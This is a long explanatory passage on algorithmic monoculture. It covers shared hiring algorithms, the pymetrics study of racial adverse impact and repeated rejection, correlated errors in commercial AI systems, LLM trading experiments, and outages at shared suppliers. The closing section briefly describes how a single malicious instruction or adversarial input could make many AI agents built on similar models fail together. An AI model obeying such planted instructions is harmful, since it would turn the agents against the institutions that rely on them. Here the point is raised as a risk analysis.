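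Suppose two colleges each make offers to 30% of the applicants from each of two equally large groups. They always agree about applicants from the first group, so 30% of that group gets at least one offer. Their opinions of applicants from the second group are independent, so 51% of that group gets at least one (1 − 0.7²). An auditor who examined each college separately would find the same offer rate for both groups. Even if the total number of places is fixed, the second group gets far more of them. The general result relies on an assumption that has been proved only for special cases, such as two colleges.

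Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove under monoculture than under polyculture, because results depend directly on one ranking instead of on many rankings and the order in which firms hire. The case of the two colleges supports this point, since neither college's records would reveal the gap. But a single algorithm leaves investigators nothing to compare it with. Jo and colleagues found that shared errors were hardest to detect when every model in the comparison made them.

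### The same people every year

Monoculture may exclude no more people than polyculture in any one year, but exclude the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that all jobs last a year and everyone then reapplies. If a shared algorithm never changes its ranking, the same people stay jobless. Under polyculture, who is jobless can depend on which firm hires first. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them A, C, B. B is jobless if the first firm hires first, and C is jobless if the second does.

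They answer that a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change. A change at the bottom of a shared ranking always changes who is jobless, but separate rankings can change without doing so. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. B is jobless, and remains so if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. Polyculture may also exclude the same people repeatedly because it is more accurate, as the firms will keep reaching the same correct conclusions.

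This answer works only if the algorithm's mistakes get corrected. If an algorithm marks Behm down for a lasting medical condition, a new qualification may not offset that. If the algorithm keeps him from working, he also won't have good recent work to show. In Peng and Garg's example, monoculture leaves a fifth of people at the 80th percentile jobless. If the errors are new each year, few of them will be jobless for long, but if the errors persist, the same capable people will be jobless every year. Polyculture would instead keep excluding people in the bottom half, which is also unequal but doesn't result from repeating a mistake.

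### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture usually leads to better hiring when the shared algorithm is no better than each separate one. But they argue that a vendor could combine the separate algorithms into one. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

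As with panels of AI reviewers, how much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. Averaging 25 estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1 if the errors are independent, but only to about 0.36 if they have a correlation of 0.5.

They think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be its lack of exploration. An employer who always hires whoever looks best never learns whether the others would have been better. In another simulation, firms hired repeatedly from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and each saw how all the hires performed. Firms that started with different information (polyculture) hired better people than firms that started with the same information, and together they learned more about who was good. Once again, pooling the different information led to even better hires, and it revealed the best candidates about as well as polyculture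 did.

Hedden and Raghavan admit that pooling may be impractical. One firm might use a personality test and another might study candidates' social media, and a vendor would have to pay for both. Combining the judgements of human hiring managers would mean asking all of them, which would defeat the purpose of an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But the two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model had that option, and each still gained by choosing the shared ranking.

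Pooling also doesn't answer Creel and Hellman's objection. A combined algorithm would make fewer mistakes, but anyone it did misjudge would have no other algorithm to try.

### Where the number of places can change

The argument about jobs doesn't apply if decision-makers accept everyone above a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work under polyculture, because there would be more jobs.

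They think lending resembles hiring, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. If so, a bank that wrongly refuses one borrower will lend the money to another. But a lender that finds too few acceptable borrowers can buy government bonds instead, and then sharing an algorithm can shut more people out, as it did with the ten lenders. Real markets probably fall between these two cases.

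The argument applies less well to public benefits. If the law entitles everyone who qualifies to a payment, wrongly refusing one person doesn't free a place for someone else. The same is true of content moderation. If ten social media platforms use the same filter and it wrongly blocks a post, the post disappears from all ten, and no other post needs to take its place. Hedden and Raghavan concede that strict monoculture would exclude more people from film awards, because nothing prevents every jury from choosing the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

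Even in hiring, the number of jobs is only roughly fixed, because some searches may fail if many firms pursue the same few people. Hedden and Raghavan mention this as a small caveat, but its size is unknown without measurement.

### When every algorithm has the same bias

In the three-candidate example, an algorithm biased against C might rank C last 80% of the time, first 10% of the time and second 10% of the time, while treating A and B alike. If both firms use this algorithm, C is jobless 80% of the time. If they use separate algorithms with the same bias, that falls only slightly, to 76.5%.

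Now suppose one of the two algorithms is biased and the other ranks people at random. C is jobless 80% of the time if both firms use the biased one, 33% if both use the random one, and about 51% if they use one each and hire in a random order. Polyculture therefore spares C the worst case but also rules out the best. It doesn't give C a much better chance of a job than if the firms tossed a coin to decide which algorithm to share.

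Hedden and Raghavan argue that correlated errors would make real polyculture less accurate than the models suggest. They are right, but correlated errors also make monoculture harder to avoid, because employers with different vendors may believe they are judging people independently when they are not. The limit on employers' losses also fails in such conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. They call their example unrealistic and prove that the limit weakens gradually when the bias is milder.

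### What counts as a chance

Many employers use algorithms only to decide which applications a person will read. In later work, Creel argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if the algorithm lets a human consider them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is like saying a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. In their view, applicants had their chance earlier, when they prepared their applications, and a system that shows more applications to humans is hardly better unless it changes who gets the jobs.

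They do concede that getting through the first screening can encourage people and give them practice at interviews, and that being considered by a human might be valuable in itself. If it is, the fixed number of jobs doesn't answer the concern about a shared algorithm, because the number of people employers consider isn't fixed. With the five employers, sharing an algorithm reduced that number by nearly four fifths.

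Hedden and Raghavan mostly avoid this problem by modelling hiring without a human stage. They reason that if fully automated monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. But this doesn't follow if human consideration matters, because in a fully automated market no applicant receives it, whether or not firms share an algorithm.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by collecting data on whether employers leave more posts empty after adopting the same vendor's algorithm, whether total lending falls when banks share a credit model, and whether the same people are still out of work a year later. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that move towards or away from monoculture. Rejection counts alone, like those in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, can't answer these questions, since someone who is rejected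 for ten positions may be hired for the eleventh.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the data. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if Broome is right about weighted lotteries, monoculture might still come closer to the ideal than polyculture. Suppose fairness requires giving the stronger of two candidates a 90% chance of getting a job and the weaker a 10% chance. Giving the stronger candidate the job outright is closer to that than tossing a fair coin.

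On Creel's contractualist view, people whom a shared algorithm shuts out could reasonably object if an easy alternative, such as some random selection, would reduce this exclusion rather than just move it to others. Hedden and Raghavan's arithmetic is a good reply if the complaint is about jobs, because giving a job to one person means that another doesn't get it. It is a much weaker reply if the complaint is that no employer ever looked at the application.

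## What a hiring vendor's records show

When a vendor screens applicants for many employers, its records show when several employers reject the same person, but few vendors let outsiders examine their records. One exception was pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games. It shared its records with Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel and two colleagues for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, under an agreement that did not let it veto their findings.

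The records run from December 2018 to December 2022. In that time 3,372,132 people submitted 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

### From games to recommendations

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, the company collected the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job there. It then trained the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position.

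A high score therefore meant that someone played the games like the employer's current staff. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of how well the scores predicted job performance.

The paper counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. This is reasonable, but the researchers don't know what each employer did with the advice. Some employers asked for several grades instead of a yes or no. Research cited in the paper found that recruiters with fewer applications shortlist people from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time.

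### Adverse impact by position

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. The company's earlier analysis also pooled its results and found nothing that would normally prompt an investigation.

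But US guidelines apply the threshold to one job at a time. The results were very different when the researchers did this for positions where enough applicants had stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 0.82% |
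| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 1.09% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most recommended group there | 11,513 | 29,320 | 1,519 |

The researchers corrected for testing hundreds of positions, so only about 5% of flagged positions should be false alarms. Without the correction, they would have flagged 17.6% of positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. The test also compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, which may have been partly due to luck. But luck can't easily explain why Asian applicants, who outnumbered white applicants, fell short at 47 positions while white applicants fell short at only four.

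Pooling can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, but that isn't the best explanation here. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Large gaps in favour of Black applicants would usually count as adverse impact on white applicants, and only four positions showed that.

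Dilution fits the figures better. Suppose a vendor screens for four positions, each with the same number of Black and white applicants. It recommends 60% of white applicants at every position, 60% of Black applicants at three positions, and 30% of Black applicants at the fourth. Black applicants are recommended at half the white rate at the fourth position, but at 87.5% of the white rate when all four are pooled (52.5% against 60%). In the pymetrics data, the recommendation rate for Black applicants at the 82 flagged positions was about 29 percentage points below that of the most recommended group. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, that shortfall is about 7 points.

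The gaps were wider for some subgroups. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, although the researchers found only 17 positions with adverse impact on women as a whole and only one with adverse impact on men. Part of the increase may come from the method, since the highest rate among eight subgroups will usually be above the highest rate among four racial groups.

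Nobody has established what caused the disparities. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance through balloon-popping, and a person close to poverty may have learned to be more cautious than someone who has never gone hungry. Bana also suspected that the employees whose results trained the models were not very diverse.

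Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence, so the researchers' summary goes too far when it says these tools "increase racial bias". The same employers might have chosen fewer Black applicants without pymetrics. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the pymetrics figure of 10.62%, which measures gaps between groups of real applicants rather than how employers treated similar applications under different names.

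About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact because they had to leave out positions where too few people answered. They certainly missed some affected applicants, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who answered differ from those who didn't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and more gave London as their city than any other. American employment law may not cover those positions, and some of the gap between Asian and white applicants may reflect differences between countries.

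Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

### Rejection from every position

Most people in the records (84%) applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% (about 3,600 people) received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none. News reports have often repeated the 4% figure, which represents only about 21 people.

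To estimate how many people would be rejected everywhere by chance, the researchers assumed that rejections were independent and multiplied the rejection rates, as the measure of outcome homogenization does. If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the baseline for being rejected from all three is 6%.

The Poisson-binomial distribution extends this calculation to every possible number of rejections. It also describes the number of heads from independent tosses of several coins, each with its own bias. The table compares this distribution with the opposite extreme, in which all three positions have the same ranking of applicants and differ only in how many are rejected.

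| Number of rejections | Independent decisions | One shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 50% |
| One | 44% | 10% |
| Two | 29% | 10% |
| All three | 6% | 30% |

Both columns average 1.2 rejections per person. With a shared ranking, fewer people fall in the middle rows and more fall in the top and bottom rows.

The researchers calculated a baseline for each applicant from the rejection rates of the positions that person had chosen, then averaged the baselines. As a rough guide, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would fewer than 0.02% of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate of rejection from all positions exceeded the baseline by far more than chance could explain.

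Employers' use of the same model explains little of this. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few people applied to two companies through the same one. A more likely cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Different models gave similar weight to the same results. Someone who played badly because they were ill or distracted could carry that result into every application for almost a year.

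Real differences between applicants could produce the same figures. Suppose a sixth of applicants have an 86% chance of rejection at any position and everyone else has a 33% chance, which keeps the average rejection rate at about 41.8%. Even if employers assessed each application separately, about 10% of people would be rejected at all four positions and about 4% at all ten, as in the pymetrics data. We therefore can't tell from the excess over the baseline whether the models repeated a mistake or correctly rejected unsuitable applicants.

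Job seekers' own choices may add to the excess. People usually stop applying once they find work, so those who reach a tenth application are more likely to have done badly in the first nine. The counts are also of positions rather than employers, and some applicants may have applied for several positions at the same one.

### Simulating more applications

A computer model gives the same answer for the same input, so pymetrics could test people for jobs they had never applied for. At the researchers' request, it ran the game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models and obtained usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

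Nobody can apply for every job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic scenario. They started with the models each person had applied through and added any others that shared applicants with them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then chose applications at random from each person's list. It took 25 applications to push systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

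The researchers chose the applications, so this result can't be due to people who stopped applying after finding work. But it could still come from real differences in suitability or from repeated mistakes.

The simulation gives some reassurance about total exclusion, because even the least successful person did well with about one model in nine or ten. But that person may not have wanted those jobs or been qualified for them. In practice, very few people would have made close to 25 applications through this vendor, since only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants made 20 or more. A recommendation also gives an applicant only a chance that a recruiter will read their application, so getting an interview could take many more attempts.

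### A comparison with fictitious applicants

To find out whether this pattern is unique to algorithms, Bommasani and the other researchers examined the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants. Bommasani's team treated applications as coming from one person if they shared a name and certain other details, such as age group, degree and club memberships.

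The baseline fit this data well. Of the 318 invented people with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if decisions were independent. Of the 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%. For every number of applications, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

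The comparison is much weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues gave each application a randomly chosen work history, so two applications under the same name could describe different careers. If an employer required a personality test, the researchers filled in answers that would pass. The invented applicants therefore didn't carry the same thin CV or poor test result from one employer to the next, as real people do, and their results would probably have been close to independent whoever did the screening.

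The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level. Some of the companies in the experiment probably used algorithms too, though from different vendors. A fair test would follow real people who applied to employers that did not share a vendor.

### Commercial prediction services

The pymetrics study builds on earlier work on AI systems in commercial use. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three recognised emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three classified text as positive or negative. In all 11 datasets, the three competing systems all failed on the same input more often than they would have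 if their failures were independent. The table shows one dataset for each task.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Improving a system did little to reduce the failures it shared with its rivals. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon cut its error rate on one set of Chinese reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 errors on reviews that both rivals also got wrong but made 78 new errors on other such reviews, so the number of shared failures didn't change. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues examined, items that both rivals had failed made up 27% of the errors available to fix but only about 10% of the gains. A company that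 tracks only its own accuracy is unlikely to notice this.

Differences in difficulty could again explain some of the shared failures. Toups and colleagues reproduced most of the pattern by assuming that 20–30% of the items had error rates two to five times the average, values they consider extreme. All three systems also misread some photographs even though human labellers agreed about the emotion, but these may still be hard for any computer system. The companies have not disclosed enough about their training data to show whether the systems had a common origin.

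In a smaller test in the same paper, two AI models and two dermatologists each judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. Both pairs gave matching results more often than independence predicts, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. This is evidence against the idea that people's decisions are naturally close to independent, although two doctors are a very small sample.

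In the test, both models also failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on images of the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on images of the lightest. The dermatologists' tendency to agree did not vary significantly with skin tone. A patient with dark skin could therefore benefit less from a second model's opinion, even after allowing for each model's own error rate on dark skin.

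These failures occurred on recordings, photographs and reviews, and their effects on people are unknown. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups said the researchers did not know who used the systems or where.

Both this study and the pymetrics study use data that end in 2022, before language models became common in hiring. Language models could make the problem worse, because rival vendors can build their tools on the same model, and even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. But an applicant can rewrite a CV between applications, whereas pymetrics let people play its games only once every 330 days.

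### Recommendations and jobs

The pymetrics records can't show whether a shared vendor leaves more people without work. They contain no hiring decisions, and they cover only a small part of most people's job searches, since the average applicant made 1.24 applications through pymetrics. Someone whom pymetrics rejected four times may have found work at a company that didn't use it. And if the number of jobs is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan assume, employers may have filled all their posts anyway, in which case hiring a rejected applicant would have left someone else without a job.

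Pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations was not fixed in this way. Correlated scores therefore leave more people with no recommendation and give others several when one might have been enough. The study supports Creel's prediction about who gets considered, but it can't settle the dispute with Hedden and Raghavan over how much being considered is worth.

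Researchers might learn more from the records about whether the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience. Applicants could replay the games after 330 days, so researchers could check whether people who failed everywhere the first time did better after replaying them. If most of them did, many of the original rejections probably reflected one bad session. If they failed again, the games may have measured something lasting, and researchers would need to find out whether it had anything to do with the job.

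## Failures that strike many institutions at once

In the pymetrics records, the same people failed screening at different employers over months or years. A shared supplier can also fail all its customers on the same day, like the system that made ten lenders refuse every applicant.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious computer failure in a given year. On average, 10 will fail each year, whether or not the failures are linked. Links affect how far a single year can stray from that average. If n institutions each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the number of failures is:

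variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance when failures are independent. The rest comes from correlation between failures at pairs of institutions. Each hospital can fail alongside 999 others, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically is from 10.

| How failures are linked | Correlation | Average failures | Standard deviation | Bad years |
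|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 10 | 3.1 | More than 20 failures in about 0.15% of years |
| Some years are riskier for everyone | 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | About 109 failures in 9% of years, none in other years |
| A shared part rarely fails | 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,000 failures in 0.1% of years, about 9 in other years |
| Everything is shared | 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1,000 failures in 1% of years, none in other years |

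The two middle rows have the same average and correlation, but the worst case is about nine times as bad in the second. An assessor therefore needs to know why failures are linked as well as how strongly. Past records may not show this. If a shared part brings down every hospital in 0.1% of years, there is a 97% chance that 30 years of records contain no such year, in which case the recorded failures will look independent.

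Correlation can change the average harm without changing the average number of failures. Suppose working hospitals can take in the patients of up to 50 failed ones. If failures are independent, there will practically always be room for everyone. If all 1,000 hospitals share one system, in 1% of years the patients of at least 950 have nowhere to go. As with clustered loan refusals, an assessor can include this in expected harm by scoring the simultaneous failures as more severe. The legal scholar Kolt would go further and give the worst outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analyses of AI rules.

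### Common causes

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and caused what engineers call a common-cause failure, disabling safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

A simple way to allow for such failures is to assume that a fixed share of each part's failures, known as beta, disables every copy of that part. If three safety valves each fail one time in a thousand and beta is 10%, all three fail together about one time in 10,000, instead of the one time in a billion expected if they failed independently. Adding a fourth valve would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too.

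Backup parts work best against physical wear, because one valve usually wears out before another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, which fails because of design mistakes. Backup parts in mechanical systems can share design flaws too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

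By then, engineers were relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its wing flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signals near Gothenburg. If the railway's two programs disagreed, the signals turned red. This is safe if the programs make different mistakes, but if both make the same one, they agree and the signal stays green.

To find out how often independently written programs fail together, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers then ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed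 independently, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. As far as the researchers could tell, the students had not copied from classmates. The first shared failures the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities.

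Backups would still have helped in this experiment. On average, a single program failed about 702 times in a million tests. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail about 37 times, even if two wrong programs always outvoted a correct one, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once in a million tests. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have revived interest in this method because they make extra versions inexpensive to write.

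The students' programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not apply to other software. But it is hard to prove that failures are independent for any program that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

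In finance, failures can also spread from one firm to another. If a bank sells assets in a hurry, their price falls, and other banks that own the same assets lose money even if they have never dealt with the first bank. Systemic risk includes both failures that spread this way and failures that share a common cause. Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, partly because they assumed that defaults in different places were only weakly correlated. House prices then fell across the United States, and borrowers in many places defaulted at about the same time.

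### Models that trade or lend alike

Similar trading methods caused trouble long before language models. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used similar statistical strategies lost heavily within a few days, while the overall stock market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one or more funds had been forced to sell, and that this caused losses at the others and made them sell too.

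Financial authorities fear that AI will make simultaneous failures more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that relying on the same models, data or infrastructure can make firms behave alike and worsen a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could misjudge risks in the same way, and compared this with the mispricing of risk before 2008. In a report, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, also listed uniform models among the features of AI that could worsen crises.

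The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. This is a sign of faster trading, but faster trading is not itself a crisis, and these authorities were mostly describing what could happen.

One fear is herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could cause it, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Later that year, two economists in the Federal Reserve system reported experimental evidence to the contrary.

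*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an earlier study of 32 financial professionals, replacing them with four language models. Traders could buy an asset, sell it, or do nothing. Each saw the price, the earlier trades, and a private signal, correct 70% of the time, about whether the asset's value had gone up or down. In one version, the price fully reflected the earlier trades, so copying them gained nothing. In the other, the price adjusted too slowly, so copying could be profitable. The table uses results from a later conference presentation (Hansen and Lee, 2026).

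| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying never pays: decisions that fully followed the private signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Copying never pays: decisions that followed the crowd | 4.9% | 0% |
| Copying can pay: decisions that fully followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Copying can pay: decisions that followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% |

The models avoided herding partly because they did not use all the useful information they had. In one case, other traders had mostly been buying and the price had reached 62. The model based its valuation only on its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Taking the earlier trades into account would have raised those values to 96 and 83, both above the price, so the model should have bought either way.

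When the researchers told the models how to make the most profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions in the version where copying could be profitable. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank would want its models to make money, so it would probably give them similar instructions or training. The absence of herding in the first test is therefore a poor guide to how a bank's models would trade.

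Another test shows more directly why it matters which model everyone uses. Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual association. On average, the models then did the opposite of what their signal implied in a quarter of decisions, but all of these errors came from one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. A quarter of traders would be wrong if they were divided equally among the four models, but all of them would be wrong if they all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, coped well with the reversed colours, and today's models are newer than any of those tested.

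Models can also trade alike without herding. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal and left the risk of everyone using the same model to other researchers. Suppose each of 100 AI traders ignores the others and follows a signal that is right 70% of the time. If each has a separate signal, about 70 will buy a good asset and 30 will sell it. If they share one signal, all 100 will buy the asset 70% of the time and sell it 30% of the time. The average number of buyers is 70 in both cases.

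Real traders often get the same signal, because they read the same news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and then quickly recovered. Many observers blamed trading programs that reacted to headlines.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents sharing a model need not make identical trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) studied agents that traded crypto tokens with real money, all using the same model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Agents sometimes rushed into the same token, but 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. This figure is only partly reassuring, because a period with a hundred purchases and a single sale would count. *Test-Time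 Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites research in live markets which found that an agent's design affected its behaviour more than the underlying model did. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in laboratory markets mostly kept prices close to an asset's real value and produced weaker bubbles than human traders do.

Similar lending models could do damage more slowly, though this too is a projection. If they all downgrade restaurants at the start of a recession, a restaurant that needs to refinance a loan may find no willing lender. Its default would then seem to confirm the forecast, and the models might downgrade other restaurants further.

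The FSB published its final guidance in October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The guidance's 12 practices are for individual firms. In response to the June draft, the campaign group Better Markets complained that the FSB treated correlated behaviour mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers, when it should be a major concern in its own right. The Cyber Risk Institute also doubted that steps taken by single institutions could fully address risks to the whole system. Both criticisms are reasonable, and the AI Act's bias checks have the same gap.

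### When one supplier fails

There is much better evidence that one supplier's failure can disrupt many institutions. The clearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike, the security company that later tested DeepSeek's code, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and many doctors in England lost access to patient records.

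Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations that provide essential services were especially likely to be CrowdStrike customers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days after its main competitors had largely recovered.

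Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, have had similar failures. On 20 October 2025, a fault in an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the AI search company Perplexity and several British banks. Amazon traced the problem to automated software that had deleted the internet address of one of its databases.

A month later, a failure at the network company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. It began when a file used by a machine-learning system that detects bots unexpectedly doubled in size. Software that could not handle the larger file crashed across Cloudflare's network. OpenAI and Anthropic built their models separately, but a customer who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

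These outages show why counting AI developers can make institutions seem more independent of one another than they are. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) notes that global technology companies control a growing number of stages of the AI supply chain. A bank that switches models could still depend on the same cloud provider. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of those that financial firms named, and the three most common model providers made up 44%.

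An FSB summary of the same report lists three things to look for: how critical a service is, how few companies supply it and how hard it would be to replace (Financial Stability Board, 2025). An outage of a chatbot that drafts emails is a nuisance. An outage would be much more serious if a bank used the same model to approve payments and had dismissed the staff who used to approve them. As firms give AI more important work, an outage of the same length could do more harm.

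Regulators have paid attention to the risk of simultaneous failures, at least in finance. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This designation allows the supervisors to oversee the companies directly.

### When one flaw works against many

Attackers can exploit shared suppliers. In 2023, criminals discovered a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and used it to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The victims included staff at the BBC and British Airways, whose payroll company used the program. The attack was deliberate, but many of the individual victims were hit by chance because the thieves had chosen the software rather than the people.

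Separately built AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that misleads one sometimes misleads another company's model too. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in tests. The Gradient Institute warns that a single malicious instruction could make every AI agent in a group fail at once if they all use the same or similar models.

Attackers also make the correlation between failures hard to estimate. Unlike an accidental fire, an attack can be timed to do the most damage. A criminal who finds a flaw that many institutions share can keep it secret and then use it against all of them on the same day. Years of small, unrelated incidents would not rule out such an attack.

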